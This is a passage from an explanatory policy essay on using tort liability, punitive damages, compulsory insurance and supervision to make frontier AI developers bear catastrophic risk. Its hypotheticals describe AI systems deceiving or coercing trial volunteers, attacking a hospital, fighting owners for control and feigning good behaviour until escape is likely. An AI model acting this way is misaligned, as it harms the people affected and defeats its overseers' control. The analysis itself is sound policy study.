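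Shavell suggests making other parties liable if they have assets of their own and can control the company that causes the harm. A parent company often meets both conditions. A legislature could also require developers to have a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some that could run their business responsibly. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but causes only $100,000 on average. A company willing to pay that average cost should be allowed to operate, even if it couldn't pay for the worst accident. On Ramakrishnan's figures, a $37.5 billion minimum would protect the public, but only a few very large companies could meet it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers compulsory insurance as an alternative.

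Prison could deter managers who have little money to lose, though Shavell notes that criminal punishment is itself costly to society.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Courts could also make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe when its model causes a smaller accident. The courts would still be working, the developer would still have money, and the accident would provide evidence of what could have gone wrong.

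The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, because so much would have to go wrong at once. For example, a system might try to hide its plans from its owners and fail. If developers had to pay enough for near misses, they would work to prevent them and would prevent some of the worst cases too.

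Hanson's formula for the damages is:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above zero and F above one. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived someone intentionally;
- its owner monitored it carelessly;
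- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole property from someone other than its owner.

Suppose lawmakers set M at $1 million and F at 2, and the patient's losses are $10 million. In the hospital case, perhaps two conditions contributed to the harm, the model's wide range of tasks and the developer's careless monitoring. The developer would then owe $11 million × 2², or $44 million. If the model had attacked the hospital by itself and deceived its owner about the attack, four conditions would apply and the damages would be $11 million × 2⁴, or $176 million.

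Hanson would make liability strict and also require insurance. He later added that most of the money beyond the victims' losses should be spread among many other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI will probably kill everyone, said he could see the rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

A court could apply this formula without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Hanson designed it this way so that people could support it whether they thought the risk was high or low. But the damages may have little to do with the actual risk. Stealing a password counts as much as fighting for control, and a model that could start a pandemic on request might meet few of the conditions.

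### Weil's formula

Weil would tie the damages to the risk itself. His example, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is an AI system running a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. The developer is lucky that the system's bad behaviour was revealed with limited damage.

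Weil starts with the harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause but that no court could make it pay for, either because it would be bankrupt or because the legal system would no longer function. He then divides that amount among the victims of smaller accidents. Each victim would receive punitive damages equal to:

expected uncollectable harm × victim's share of ordinary damages × relevance of the accident

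The last term depends on how much precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil calls this the accident's "elasticity". It is 1 if measures that halve the accidents also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. An accident's relevance is its elasticity divided by the average elasticity of all the developer's smaller accidents.

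In an interview with AXRP, Weil imagined a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths. At about $10 million per life, roughly what US agencies use, the expected harm is $1 billion. If five patients in the drug trial were each owed $10 million in ordinary damages and their injuries were equally relevant, each would receive:

$1 billion × ($10 million / $50 million) × 1 = $200 million

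Weil's interview example also included a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, that adds 8,000 expected deaths, valued at $80 billion. Each patient's punitive damages would then rise from $200 million to $16.2 billion, and almost all of that award would depend on a probability that nobody can measure directly.

Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate these probabilities. Evaluators would list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate how likely the model was to be capable of it, and how likely the catastrophe would be if it was. For instance, a 10% chance that a model could help cause a deadly outbreak, and a one in 1,000 chance of an outbreak if it could, would give the one in 10,000 figure above. The total would be a minimum, since the evaluators might miss other dangers.

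If a developer skipped the assessment, the court would lack some of this evidence. In principle this would not reduce the damages, because Weil wants the jury to base them on the risk that the developer knew or should have known about when it trained or released the model. In practice, the victims would have to pay experts to reconstruct the risk years later. A legislature could help them by letting the jury assume the higher of two reasonable estimates when the developer skipped the assessment.

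### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

Current law would not allow most of this, because a developer owes punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not for carelessness. Weil would drop that requirement for these cases. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

But a legislature can't remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million of ordinary damages, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times ordinary damages would be constitutional. In the drug trial, Weil's formula requires $1 billion in punitive damages, which is 20 times the five patients' ordinary damages. If a court reduced this to nine times, the patients would receive $450 million in total, less than half of what the formula requires.

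*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle. A jury had awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages to a smoker's widow. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to them when deciding how badly the company behaved. The Court also said the potential harm it had allowed juries to consider in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the $1 billion represents potential harm to people other than the plaintiff.

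In the AXRP interview, Weil accepts that juries would have to stay within the constitutional limits. Lawmakers might avoid some of the difficulty by making the developer pay the extra money to the state as a charge for creating the risk. But the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines, so a court would still have to decide whether a catastrophe that never happened could justify the amount.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

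Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and each side in a lawsuit would choose its own experts. Weil has two replies. The jury would only have to estimate the danger that this developer should have recognised in this system, not the danger from AI in general. The jury also wouldn't have to be very accurate, because if some awards are too high and others too low, developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount on average.

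The second reply works less well for a company that might be judgment-proof. Suppose the right award is $4 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $7 billion. The average award is correct, so a company that could pay either amount would expect to pay the right amount on average. But a developer with $5 billion can't pay the larger award in full, so it expects to pay an average of only $3 billion, which gives it too little reason to be careful.

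Hindsight bias may also lead juries to err in the same direction. Weil writes in his article that evaluators should not treat the fact that the accident happened as a reason to raise their estimates. In the interview, he says a jury can learn something from how the system failed but should not read too much into it. Jurors may find that distinction hard to follow.

### Preventing only the small accidents

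A developer might respond to these rules by preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing nothing about the larger danger. In the drug trial, the developer could stop the system from contacting patients without making it less deceptive.

Weil designed his formula to discourage this. If the developer prevented four of the five injuries but did not reduce the risk of catastrophe, it would owe less in ordinary damages but still owe $1 billion in punitive damages, all of it to the one patient still injured. To reduce that sum, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The formula also gives more weight to accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe, so that preventing them is useful in itself.

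The formula fails if the developer also prevents the fifth injury, because nobody could then sue. The developer would save the whole $1 billion without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this exception.

The award must be larger if the accident was not certain to happen. Suppose the drug trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong. If the developer owes $1 billion when it does, it expects to pay an average of $100 million for creating a risk that costs society $1 billion. The award would have to be $10 billion to give the developer the right incentive. Weil's formula can produce this award if the court divides each victim's loss by the $5 million in damages that the developer could have expected on average before the accident, rather than by the $50 million it caused. But a developer with $5 billion could pay only half of that award, so it would be judgment-proof again, and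 rarer small accidents would require even larger awards.

### Catastrophes without a warning

Some catastrophes may happen without any smaller accident that someone could sue over. Hanson expects many near misses, which is plausible for AI agents that escape control. The attack on Hugging Face did real damage without being a catastrophe. But most of the other times OpenAI lost control of agents may have hurt nobody, so nobody could sue.

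Near misses are less likely to lead to lawsuits when the danger is a terrorist with a biological weapon. If a model helps several people try to make a pathogen and they all fail, they will not report it, and there may be no victim. The first attempt that causes an injury could be the one that starts a pandemic. A very capable model with the goal of escaping might also behave well until it calculated a high chance of success.

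Weil accepts that his framework would work poorly if developers expected few near misses. The framework depends on what developers expect when they decide to release a model, so a developer that wrongly thought near misses were rare would also have too little reason to be careful. His main answer is compulsory insurance, because an insurer would have to be satisfied about the risk before the release.

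### Taking risks to avoid ruin

Large damages can also make a struggling developer more reckless. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets expects to lose a $6 billion lawsuit, perhaps over a near miss. It could release a new model immediately, without the required assessment. The model has a 30% chance of earning $4 billion and a 70% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. On average, the release would lose $200 million, so a developer with $5 billion and no lawsuit would not go ahead.

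The owners of the developer facing ruin would see it differently, because they will lose the company to the lawsuit if they do nothing. If the release succeeds, they will have $9 billion and keep $3 billion after paying the $6 billion. If it fails, they will be no worse off than if they had done nothing. The release is worth an average of $900 million to them, and the new victims bear most of the loss if it fails.

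Akey and Appel found some evidence of this behaviour. The rise in pollution after *Bestfoods* came mainly from plants whose parent companies were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Those companies may have cut spending on pollution control to pay more urgent bills. The increase was also concentrated in companies whose executives stood to gain more from volatile share prices.

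Akey and Appel note that studies of other industries conflict, and cite work by Gormley and Matsa as evidence against the theory. Gormley and Matsa's *Growing Out of Trouble?* (2010) links companies' responses to the risk of large losses to managers' shareholdings and how well outsiders supervise the managers. Managers may be more cautious than shareholders if they would lose their jobs and reputations after a failure. At a frontier developer, however, the managers may be founders who own large stakes and would rather gamble than lose the company to a competitor.

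Higher damages would not deter a company that already could not pay for the harm. A court could instead order it not to release the model until it had completed the assessment, and could fine or imprison managers who disobeyed.

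## Can insurance cover what developers cannot pay?

The main argument for making AI developers buy liability insurance is that an insurer would have a reason to prevent losses too large for the developer to pay. A developer with $5 billion in assets has little reason to worry about the last $195 billion of a $200 billion catastrophe. An insurer that would have to pay all of it could refuse coverage until the developer finished its required assessment. But no insurer offers anything close to that amount, and experience with insurance against cyberattacks suggests that insurers do not always check how careful their customers are.

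### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. To do this safely, it must estimate how often losses will happen and how much they will cost. Any single disaster must also leave most customers unharmed, and the worst possible loss must be limited.

Insurers can estimate some AI risks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to predict crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide. They are much less hopeful about malware, because the victim and the insurer may never learn that an attacker used AI to write it. Losses also vary enormously in size. The CSIS think-tank report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information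 from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Losses that happen together are a separate problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance per year of an attack that costs $6 million. The insurer expects ten attacks a year, costing $60 million. If the attacks are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is under 0.2%, so an insurer with $120 million can nearly always pay. Now suppose all the hospitals use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it leads to attacks on all of them. The average cost is still $60 million a year, but in a year when the attacks happen, the insurer owes $6 billion.

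aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims. Attackers who use AI can also cause that many claims at once, even when their victims don't use AI. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law* points out that an AI agent can cheaply repeat the same attack on thousands of computer systems that share a known weakness.

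The cost of a pandemic has no useful upper limit. An insurer can limit its own loss by capping the policy, but somebody else bears the rest. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests covering the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could bring in investors from outside the insurance industry, but those investors would also want to know how likely the disaster was.

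In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. According to CSIS, AI failed three of them outright and met only one without difficulty. It failed one because of the maximum possible loss, and another because customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI, which makes it hard for an insurer to tell a careful customer from a careless one.

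### The market in 2026

Most general business policies predate generative AI and cover it because they do not mention it, but many insurers are preparing to exclude it. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* explains that the organisation that writes standard wording for US policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 general liability policies. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers may still choose not to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

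Specialist insurers offer AI cover, but mostly in small amounts. CFC added it to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. According to CSIS, specialist policies cover at most $25–50 million per customer.

Frontier developers have more insurance, but still very little compared with the cost of a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. This could pay for the patient's injuries many times over, but it is 0.15% of $200 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds.

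Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can make a developer set money aside. But unless the captive buys cover from other insurers, it adds no outside money and gives nobody independent a reason to ask for a test.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect these concerns to prove exaggerated. Cyber insurance also started with tiny policies, and it is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. AI cover for ordinary business risks may well grow the same way, but selling more policies would not by itself make a $200 billion loss insurable.

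### How an insurer could enforce an assessment

Suppose the law required developers to have liability insurance before releasing a frontier model. Before covering the model in the hospital case, an insurer could ask for the cyber evaluation, have its own experts check it and set the premium based on the results. If the developer had skipped the evaluation, the insurer could refuse coverage, and without it the developer could not lawfully release the model in March.

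Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other tools insurers can use, such as monitoring customers and making them pay part of each loss. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers insurers to private verifiers because an insurer that approves a weak evaluation may have to pay the victims from its own capital, whereas a verifier may lose its licence.

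In the earlier example of a $2 million test, an untested model caused $10 million of harm on average, and testing it and fixing any danger reduced this to $2.5 million. If victims could recover for all the harm, an insurer could charge $7.5 million less for a model whose developer had tested and fixed it. The test and the fix cost $5 million on average, so the developer would save money by doing them. It would have to pay the premium in advance, even if a disaster would leave it with too little money to compensate the victims.

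But if half of the suits against untested developers fail, as in the earlier example, the insurer expects to pay only $5 million for an untested model. It can offer a discount of only $2.5 million, so the developer saves money by skipping the test. Insurance premiums therefore reflect the weaknesses of liability law as well as its strengths. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian draft report, makes the same basic objection to relying on insurance without liability.

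An insurer could also refuse to pay for harm that followed a missed assessment. This would pressure developers to do the assessment, but it would leave the patient without the money that compulsory insurance was supposed to provide. A better rule would make the insurer pay her first and then let it recover the money from the developer. British law has a similar rule for compulsory motor insurance. Under such a rule, the insurer would have a strong reason to check before the release that the developer had done the assessment, because the developer might be bankrupt by the time the insurer asked for the money back.

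### What happened with cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting the U.S. Department of Homeland Security held in 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and to charge less to companies that took them, which they hoped would improve computer security.

The market grew, but insurers mostly did not offer the discounts. They relied on questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. A company could truthfully say yes even if it had forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower them. An insurer that wanted to inspect its customers' systems risked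 losing them to a competitor that only sent a questionnaire.

Insurers also struggled to learn which precautions worked. Most companies had no duty to report attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Even after paying a claim, an insurer might not know which precautions had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers supply lawyers to oversee investigations, and that these lawyers sometimes don't want the failures recorded because victims could use the records in court.

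If AI insurers behaved the same way, compulsory cover could make developers less careful. In Ramakrishnan's $200 billion example, an uninsured developer with $5 billion chose the basic safety regime. If an insurer covered the whole loss and charged the same premium whatever the developer did, the developer would save $10 million by choosing no safety regime. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning people take less care when somebody else will pay.

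Other writers see more success in the history of cyber insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* links insurers' nervousness in the 2010s to the spread of multi-factor authentication. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that insurers gave better advice as they gathered more data. Neither point shows that insured companies suffered fewer attacks as a result. Together they suggest that insurers can spread a simple precaution once they know it works, but evaluating a frontier model is not a simple precaution.

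A legal duty to assess models would remove some of these obstacles. An insurer would not have to persuade a developer to run tests, and a rival insurer could not win the developer's business by requiring none. But the insurer would still need experts who could recognise a weak evaluation.

### One insurer for a few developers

Trout is more optimistic about frontier AI, if governments design the market carefully. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer, but says the company did not fund the research.

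In Trout's view, insurance can reduce harm only where companies are too careless because they lack assets, are racing competitors or have overconfident founders. It helps less when products injure the company's own customers, because companies already want to keep customers from going elsewhere. It could help most when a rare disaster hurts strangers. The patient in the hospital case was a stranger to the developer, although an attack on one hospital is smaller than the disasters Trout has in mind.

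Whether insurance reduces harm depends on the insurer and the market. Trout argues against a broad requirement that covers many companies and routine risks, and prefers one that covers only a few large developers and only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. This narrower requirement would encourage developers to use a single specialist insurer, ideally one owned by its customers (a mutual). It would also bar them from meeting the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only its owner.

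Much of the evidence from cyber insurance would not apply to a single mutual insurer owned by the developers. It could not lose customers to a more lenient insurer, and it would have few enough customers to examine each model closely. It could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone, much as American car insurers pay for crash tests. The developers might prefer low premiums to strict inspections, but each would also be paying for the others' accidents and so would have a reason to want its competitors inspected properly.

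The amount of cover is a bigger problem. Suppose a mutual offered $300 million of cover to the developer in the $200 billion example. Moving from the basic safety regime to the comprehensive one would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.1%, which would cut the insurer's expected payment by only $2.7 million. The comprehensive regime costs $190 million more, so no discount the insurer could afford would persuade the developer to adopt it. Premiums and damages would persuade the developer only if the cover and the developer's own assets together exceeded $37.5 billion.

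An insurer with less money could still refuse cover. If refusal stopped the release, the developer would lose far more than $2.7 million.

### Texas oil wells

Texas has tried something similar with oil and gas. A bankrupt producer can leave behind unplugged wells, which may leak methane or pollute groundwater, and the state may have to plug them. In 2001 the legislature required producers to post bonds, which are promises by an outside company to pay if the producer does not. The price of a bond depended on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

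Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the rule's effects. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower compared outcomes before and after the change, and compared Texas with Louisiana to check that a national trend did not explain the difference.

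The results in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* are large:

- About 15% of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 9% the year before. Among the smallest fifth of producers, the figure rose from about 17% to 28%. Among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%.
- Producers that left the industry had been abandoning about 0.08 wells for each lease they operated. This fell to about 0.025.
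- Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter.
- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs. The comparison with Louisiana gives a smaller fall of 51%.
- Oil and gas output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of producers.

Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

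The bonds achieved this even though they were small. Texas Statutes set the amount at $250,000 for a producer with 100 or more wells, which is at most $2,500 per well. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. In fiscal year 2015, bonds from bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of what Texas spent on plugging, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas.

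A likely explanation is that producers with bad records struggled to find a bond they could afford, and they could not renew their licences without one. This is encouraging for using insurers to enforce assessments, since even modest cover might work if developers could not release a model without it. But bond issuers in Texas could look up a producer's past violations and knew roughly what plugging a well would cost, whereas AI insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

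Companies may also transfer the liability to another company. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that low-revenue wells are especially likely to be transferred to low-revenue companies, and that companies are less likely to plug wells after a transfer. An insurance rule for AI would have to keep applying to a model if its developer transferred it to a subsidiary.

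### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a catastrophe. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the full risk of a reactor accident, and has since extended it to 2065. The Act compensates victims through layers of funding, with amounts last adjusted in 2023 and 2024.

| Layer | Who pays? | How much? |
|---|---|---|
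| Insurance bought in advance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million for each site |
| Contributions after an accident | Every operator of a large power reactor | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion from about 95 reactors |
| Anything above that | Nobody automatically; Congress has promised to consider further compensation | No fixed amount |

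The insurance pool spreads the first $500 million among many companies, inspects nuclear plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. If an accident costs more, operators across the country contribute in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor, no matter who caused it. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up a joint institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance.

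In nuclear power, insurance supplements a licensing system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires proof of cover before a plant can operate, but it also approves the design, inspects the plant and can shut it down. An operator must meet the safety requirements even if an insurer would cover the plant without them.

### What would an AI version need?

Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on the insurance nuclear plant operators must carry. CSIS objects that the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, applies to roughly a hundred reactors in known places, all overseen by one agency. There are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators, so deciding who must carry insurance should be manageable. Tracing the harm is harder, because a model can cause damage anywhere and a thief can copy it.

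A legislature would first have to make developers clearly liable. Trout favours liability without proof of fault, partly because it gives insurers less opportunity to save money by helping customers defeat claims. A public authority would then have to check the cover and stop any release without it.

Each company would also have to contribute much more after an accident. If five developers had to provide the same $16 billion as the nuclear operators, each would owe about $3 billion. The largest could pay this, but a new competitor might not be able to, and a serious accident might ruin the companies that were supposed to contribute. The government would probably have to provide another layer, as it did for nuclear power in 1957. It would then need its own experts to avoid subsidising careless developers.

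The Price-Anderson Act also caps what the nuclear industry must pay, and a cap can weaken the incentive to be careful. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with more than $200 billion would choose the comprehensive safety regime under strict liability with no cap. If the law capped its liability at $16 billion, it would choose the advanced regime instead, because that would cost it $130 million in total, compared with $216 million for the comprehensive one. The average cost to society would rise from $400 million to $1.05 billion.

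The Supreme Court considered this objection in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) and upheld the cap. It reasoned that licensing remained just as strict, and that an operator could suffer huge financial losses from its own accident regardless of what it owed to others. The Three Mile Island accident a year later supports the point about operators' losses. Insurers paid about $71 million for claims by the public, while cleaning up the reactor cost around $1 billion. The cap's own effect is hard to measure because every American power reactor also operates under a licence.

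Both of these restraints are weaker for an AI developer. No American authority licenses its models, and it may still have a working copy of a model after an attack involving that model ruins a hospital's servers. It could lose customers and investors, but perhaps not for long.

Kierans and colleagues suggest using a cap to encourage developers to seek federal certification of their safety practices. A legislature could go further and remove the cap from any developer that skipped a required assessment. In the example, if the comprehensive regime included the assessment, the developer with $200 billion would choose that regime, because skipping the assessment would raise its possible liability from $16 billion to $200 billion. Losing the cap would make no difference to the developer with $5 billion, which could not pay even the capped amount.

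## Should liability replace supervision or support it?

Liability works reasonably well for harms that a victim can trace and a developer can pay for, such as the attack on the hospital. It works badly for a $200 billion catastrophe, and insurance does not yet cover the shortfall. This is the main argument for supervision, in which a public authority enforces rules before release. But supervisors make mistakes too, and economists have tried to work out when a society should use liability, supervision or both.

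### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over supervision when the injurer knows more about the risk than the regulator does. Someone who cuts down a tree in his garden can judge better than any official whether it will hit the neighbour's garage. Similarly, a frontier developer knows more about its model than the government does, but this advantage depends on the developer having assessed the model's risks. A company that skipped its cyber evaluation doesn't know whether its model can attack a hospital, and the prospect of lawsuits can discourage it from finding out. Governments may also know things that developers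 don't, such as which terrorist groups want a biological weapon and what they still lack. Comparing what each side knows therefore doesn't clearly favour either liability or supervision for frontier AI.

Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to prefer supervision for catastrophes, but not for smaller harms. Their chance of escaping a lawsuit is a reason to prefer it more broadly, because many victims of AI-written malware will never learn that AI was involved. Some harms also have no obvious plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of election interference, which can damage a whole country without injuring anybody in a way a court would recognise.

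Liability costs less to run than supervision, because courts act only after harm, while a supervisor must also check models that would never have hurt anyone. But the difference is small because there are so few frontier developers. A supervisor that spent $2 million on each of 20 major releases a year would spend $40 million. In Ramakrishnan's $200 billion example, moving one developer from the basic safety regime to the comprehensive one would leave society about $1.6 billion better off on average.

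### A lower minimum, with lawsuits above it

Some of the tests favour liability and others favour supervision, which suggests using both. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analyses how they would work together. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how that figure varies across companies. The regulator therefore has to set one minimum level of care for everybody, and the best it can do is choose the level that suits an average company. As a result, safe companies spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little.

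Under strict liability, companies adjust their care to their own risk. Each one weighs the cost of care against the chance of an accident multiplied by:

probability of a lawsuit × (harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Under liability, more dangerous companies generally take more care, but they still take too little if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. When a country uses both liability and regulation, the regulator can often lower the minimum standard of care, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

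Shavell illustrates this with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator acting alone should require each company to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows the best minimum to require when victims can also sue.

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Best minimum | Which companies would exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm |
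| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | None |

Combining liability with supervision works better than either alone in the first two rows. In the last row, liability adds nothing, because the threat of a lawsuit would never make a company spend more than about $80.

A frontier developer facing a $200 billion catastrophe may resemble the companies in the last row, since its assets are small compared with the harm. A legislature should therefore be slow to treat victims' right to sue as a reason to weaken required assessments for catastrophic risks. For harms the size of the hospital attack, it could more safely require only a modest assessment and rely on lawsuits to make developers do more.

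Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies don't. For the companies in the first row, the best minimum rises from $70 to $81 if an accident would cause $10,000 more harm than they expect, and no minimum is necessary if it would cause $10,000 less. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly worry that the AI developers most eager to release a model may be the ones that most underestimate its danger. Liability has little effect on a company that wrongly expects no accidents, but a required assessment still applies to it.

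### When developers can't predict the verdict

Under negligence, a developer also has to guess how much testing a court will demand. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) shows that this uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Each week of testing costs a developer $4 million and reduces the expected harm. In one version, the jury has an 80% chance of demanding three weeks of testing and a 20% chance of demanding four. In the other, the jury is equally likely to accept any test, however short, or to demand ten weeks. A developer that does less testing than the jury demands pays for all the harm. The figures are in millions of dollars.

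| Weeks of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total for society | Developer's total, three or four weeks | Developer's total, any test or ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 27 |
| 2 | 8 | 36 | 44 | 44 | 26 |
| 3 | 12 | 30 | 42 | 18 | 27 |
| 4 | 16 | 28 | 44 | 16 | 30 |

Three weeks would be best for society. If the jury could demand either three or four weeks, the developer does four, because the extra week removes its remaining chance of losing in court. If the jury might accept any amount or demand ten weeks, the developer does only two. A third week would not improve its chances in court, and the developer expects to pay for only half of the harm that week would prevent.

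Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of low uncertainty and genetic engineering, which was then new, as an example of high uncertainty. Frontier AI is closer to genetic engineering, because competent evaluators still disagree about how to test a model. A legal minimum of three weeks would correct the developer's choice of two. Kolstad and colleagues also conclude that the minimum should be lower when victims can sue than when the regulator acts alone.

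Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that their model doesn't explain why liability is needed, since a well-chosen rule would produce the ideal result by itself. In the table, too, a three-week rule would be enough even if nobody could sue. The objection is weaker for AI, because no supervisor knows that three weeks is the right answer.

### Rich and poor developers

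Schmitz also thinks Shavell's case for combining the systems relies too heavily on mistakes by courts. If only one victim in four sues, a court could multiply damages by four, which would give companies the right incentive as long as they could pay. Schmitz finds that if courts did this and all companies were equally wealthy, one system would always be enough. The better system would be regulation if the companies were poor and liability if they were rich.

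Schmitz shows that combining liability with a legal minimum can be the best choice when companies differ in wealth, as real ones do. The minimum restrains companies too poor to fear a lawsuit, while liability makes richer companies exceed the minimum if they are more dangerous. In principle, a government could apply the minimum only to poor companies, though Schmitz notes that people might object to the unequal treatment.

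The American state laws do the opposite, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Schmitz's reasoning suggests that smaller companies need these duties more, since a large company has more to lose in court. One reply is that Schmitz assumes a company's wealth does not affect how much harm it could cause, but training the most capable models takes a lot of money. Another is that even the largest developer could not pay for a catastrophe costing trillions. Schmitz's reasoning does support extending required assessments to smaller companies if they become able to train dangerous models cheaply.

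### The exchange of 2024

Two articles in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, debated whether liability or regulation should come first for frontier AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued in May 2024 that tort law should have a "subsidiary" role, and they would probably have preferred regulation if forced to choose. They argued that causation is difficult to prove and that a developer can pay only a limited amount. They added that tort law may develop too slowly, because years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most cases settle before a judge can clarify the law.

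They wanted to keep tort law even after a country adopts strong regulation. Courts can consider new technology case by case, without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may also find it harder to influence judges in many states than one central agency. Where a regulator would struggle to detect a breach, the prospect of paying victims gives a company another reason to comply.

In August, Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the central problem is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. He contrasted AI with climate change, where a government can tax carbon because it can measure emissions, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expected that officials would struggle to measure the risk of each decision a developer makes, but victims could more often trace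 harm to a particular system, so liability would work better than a tax.

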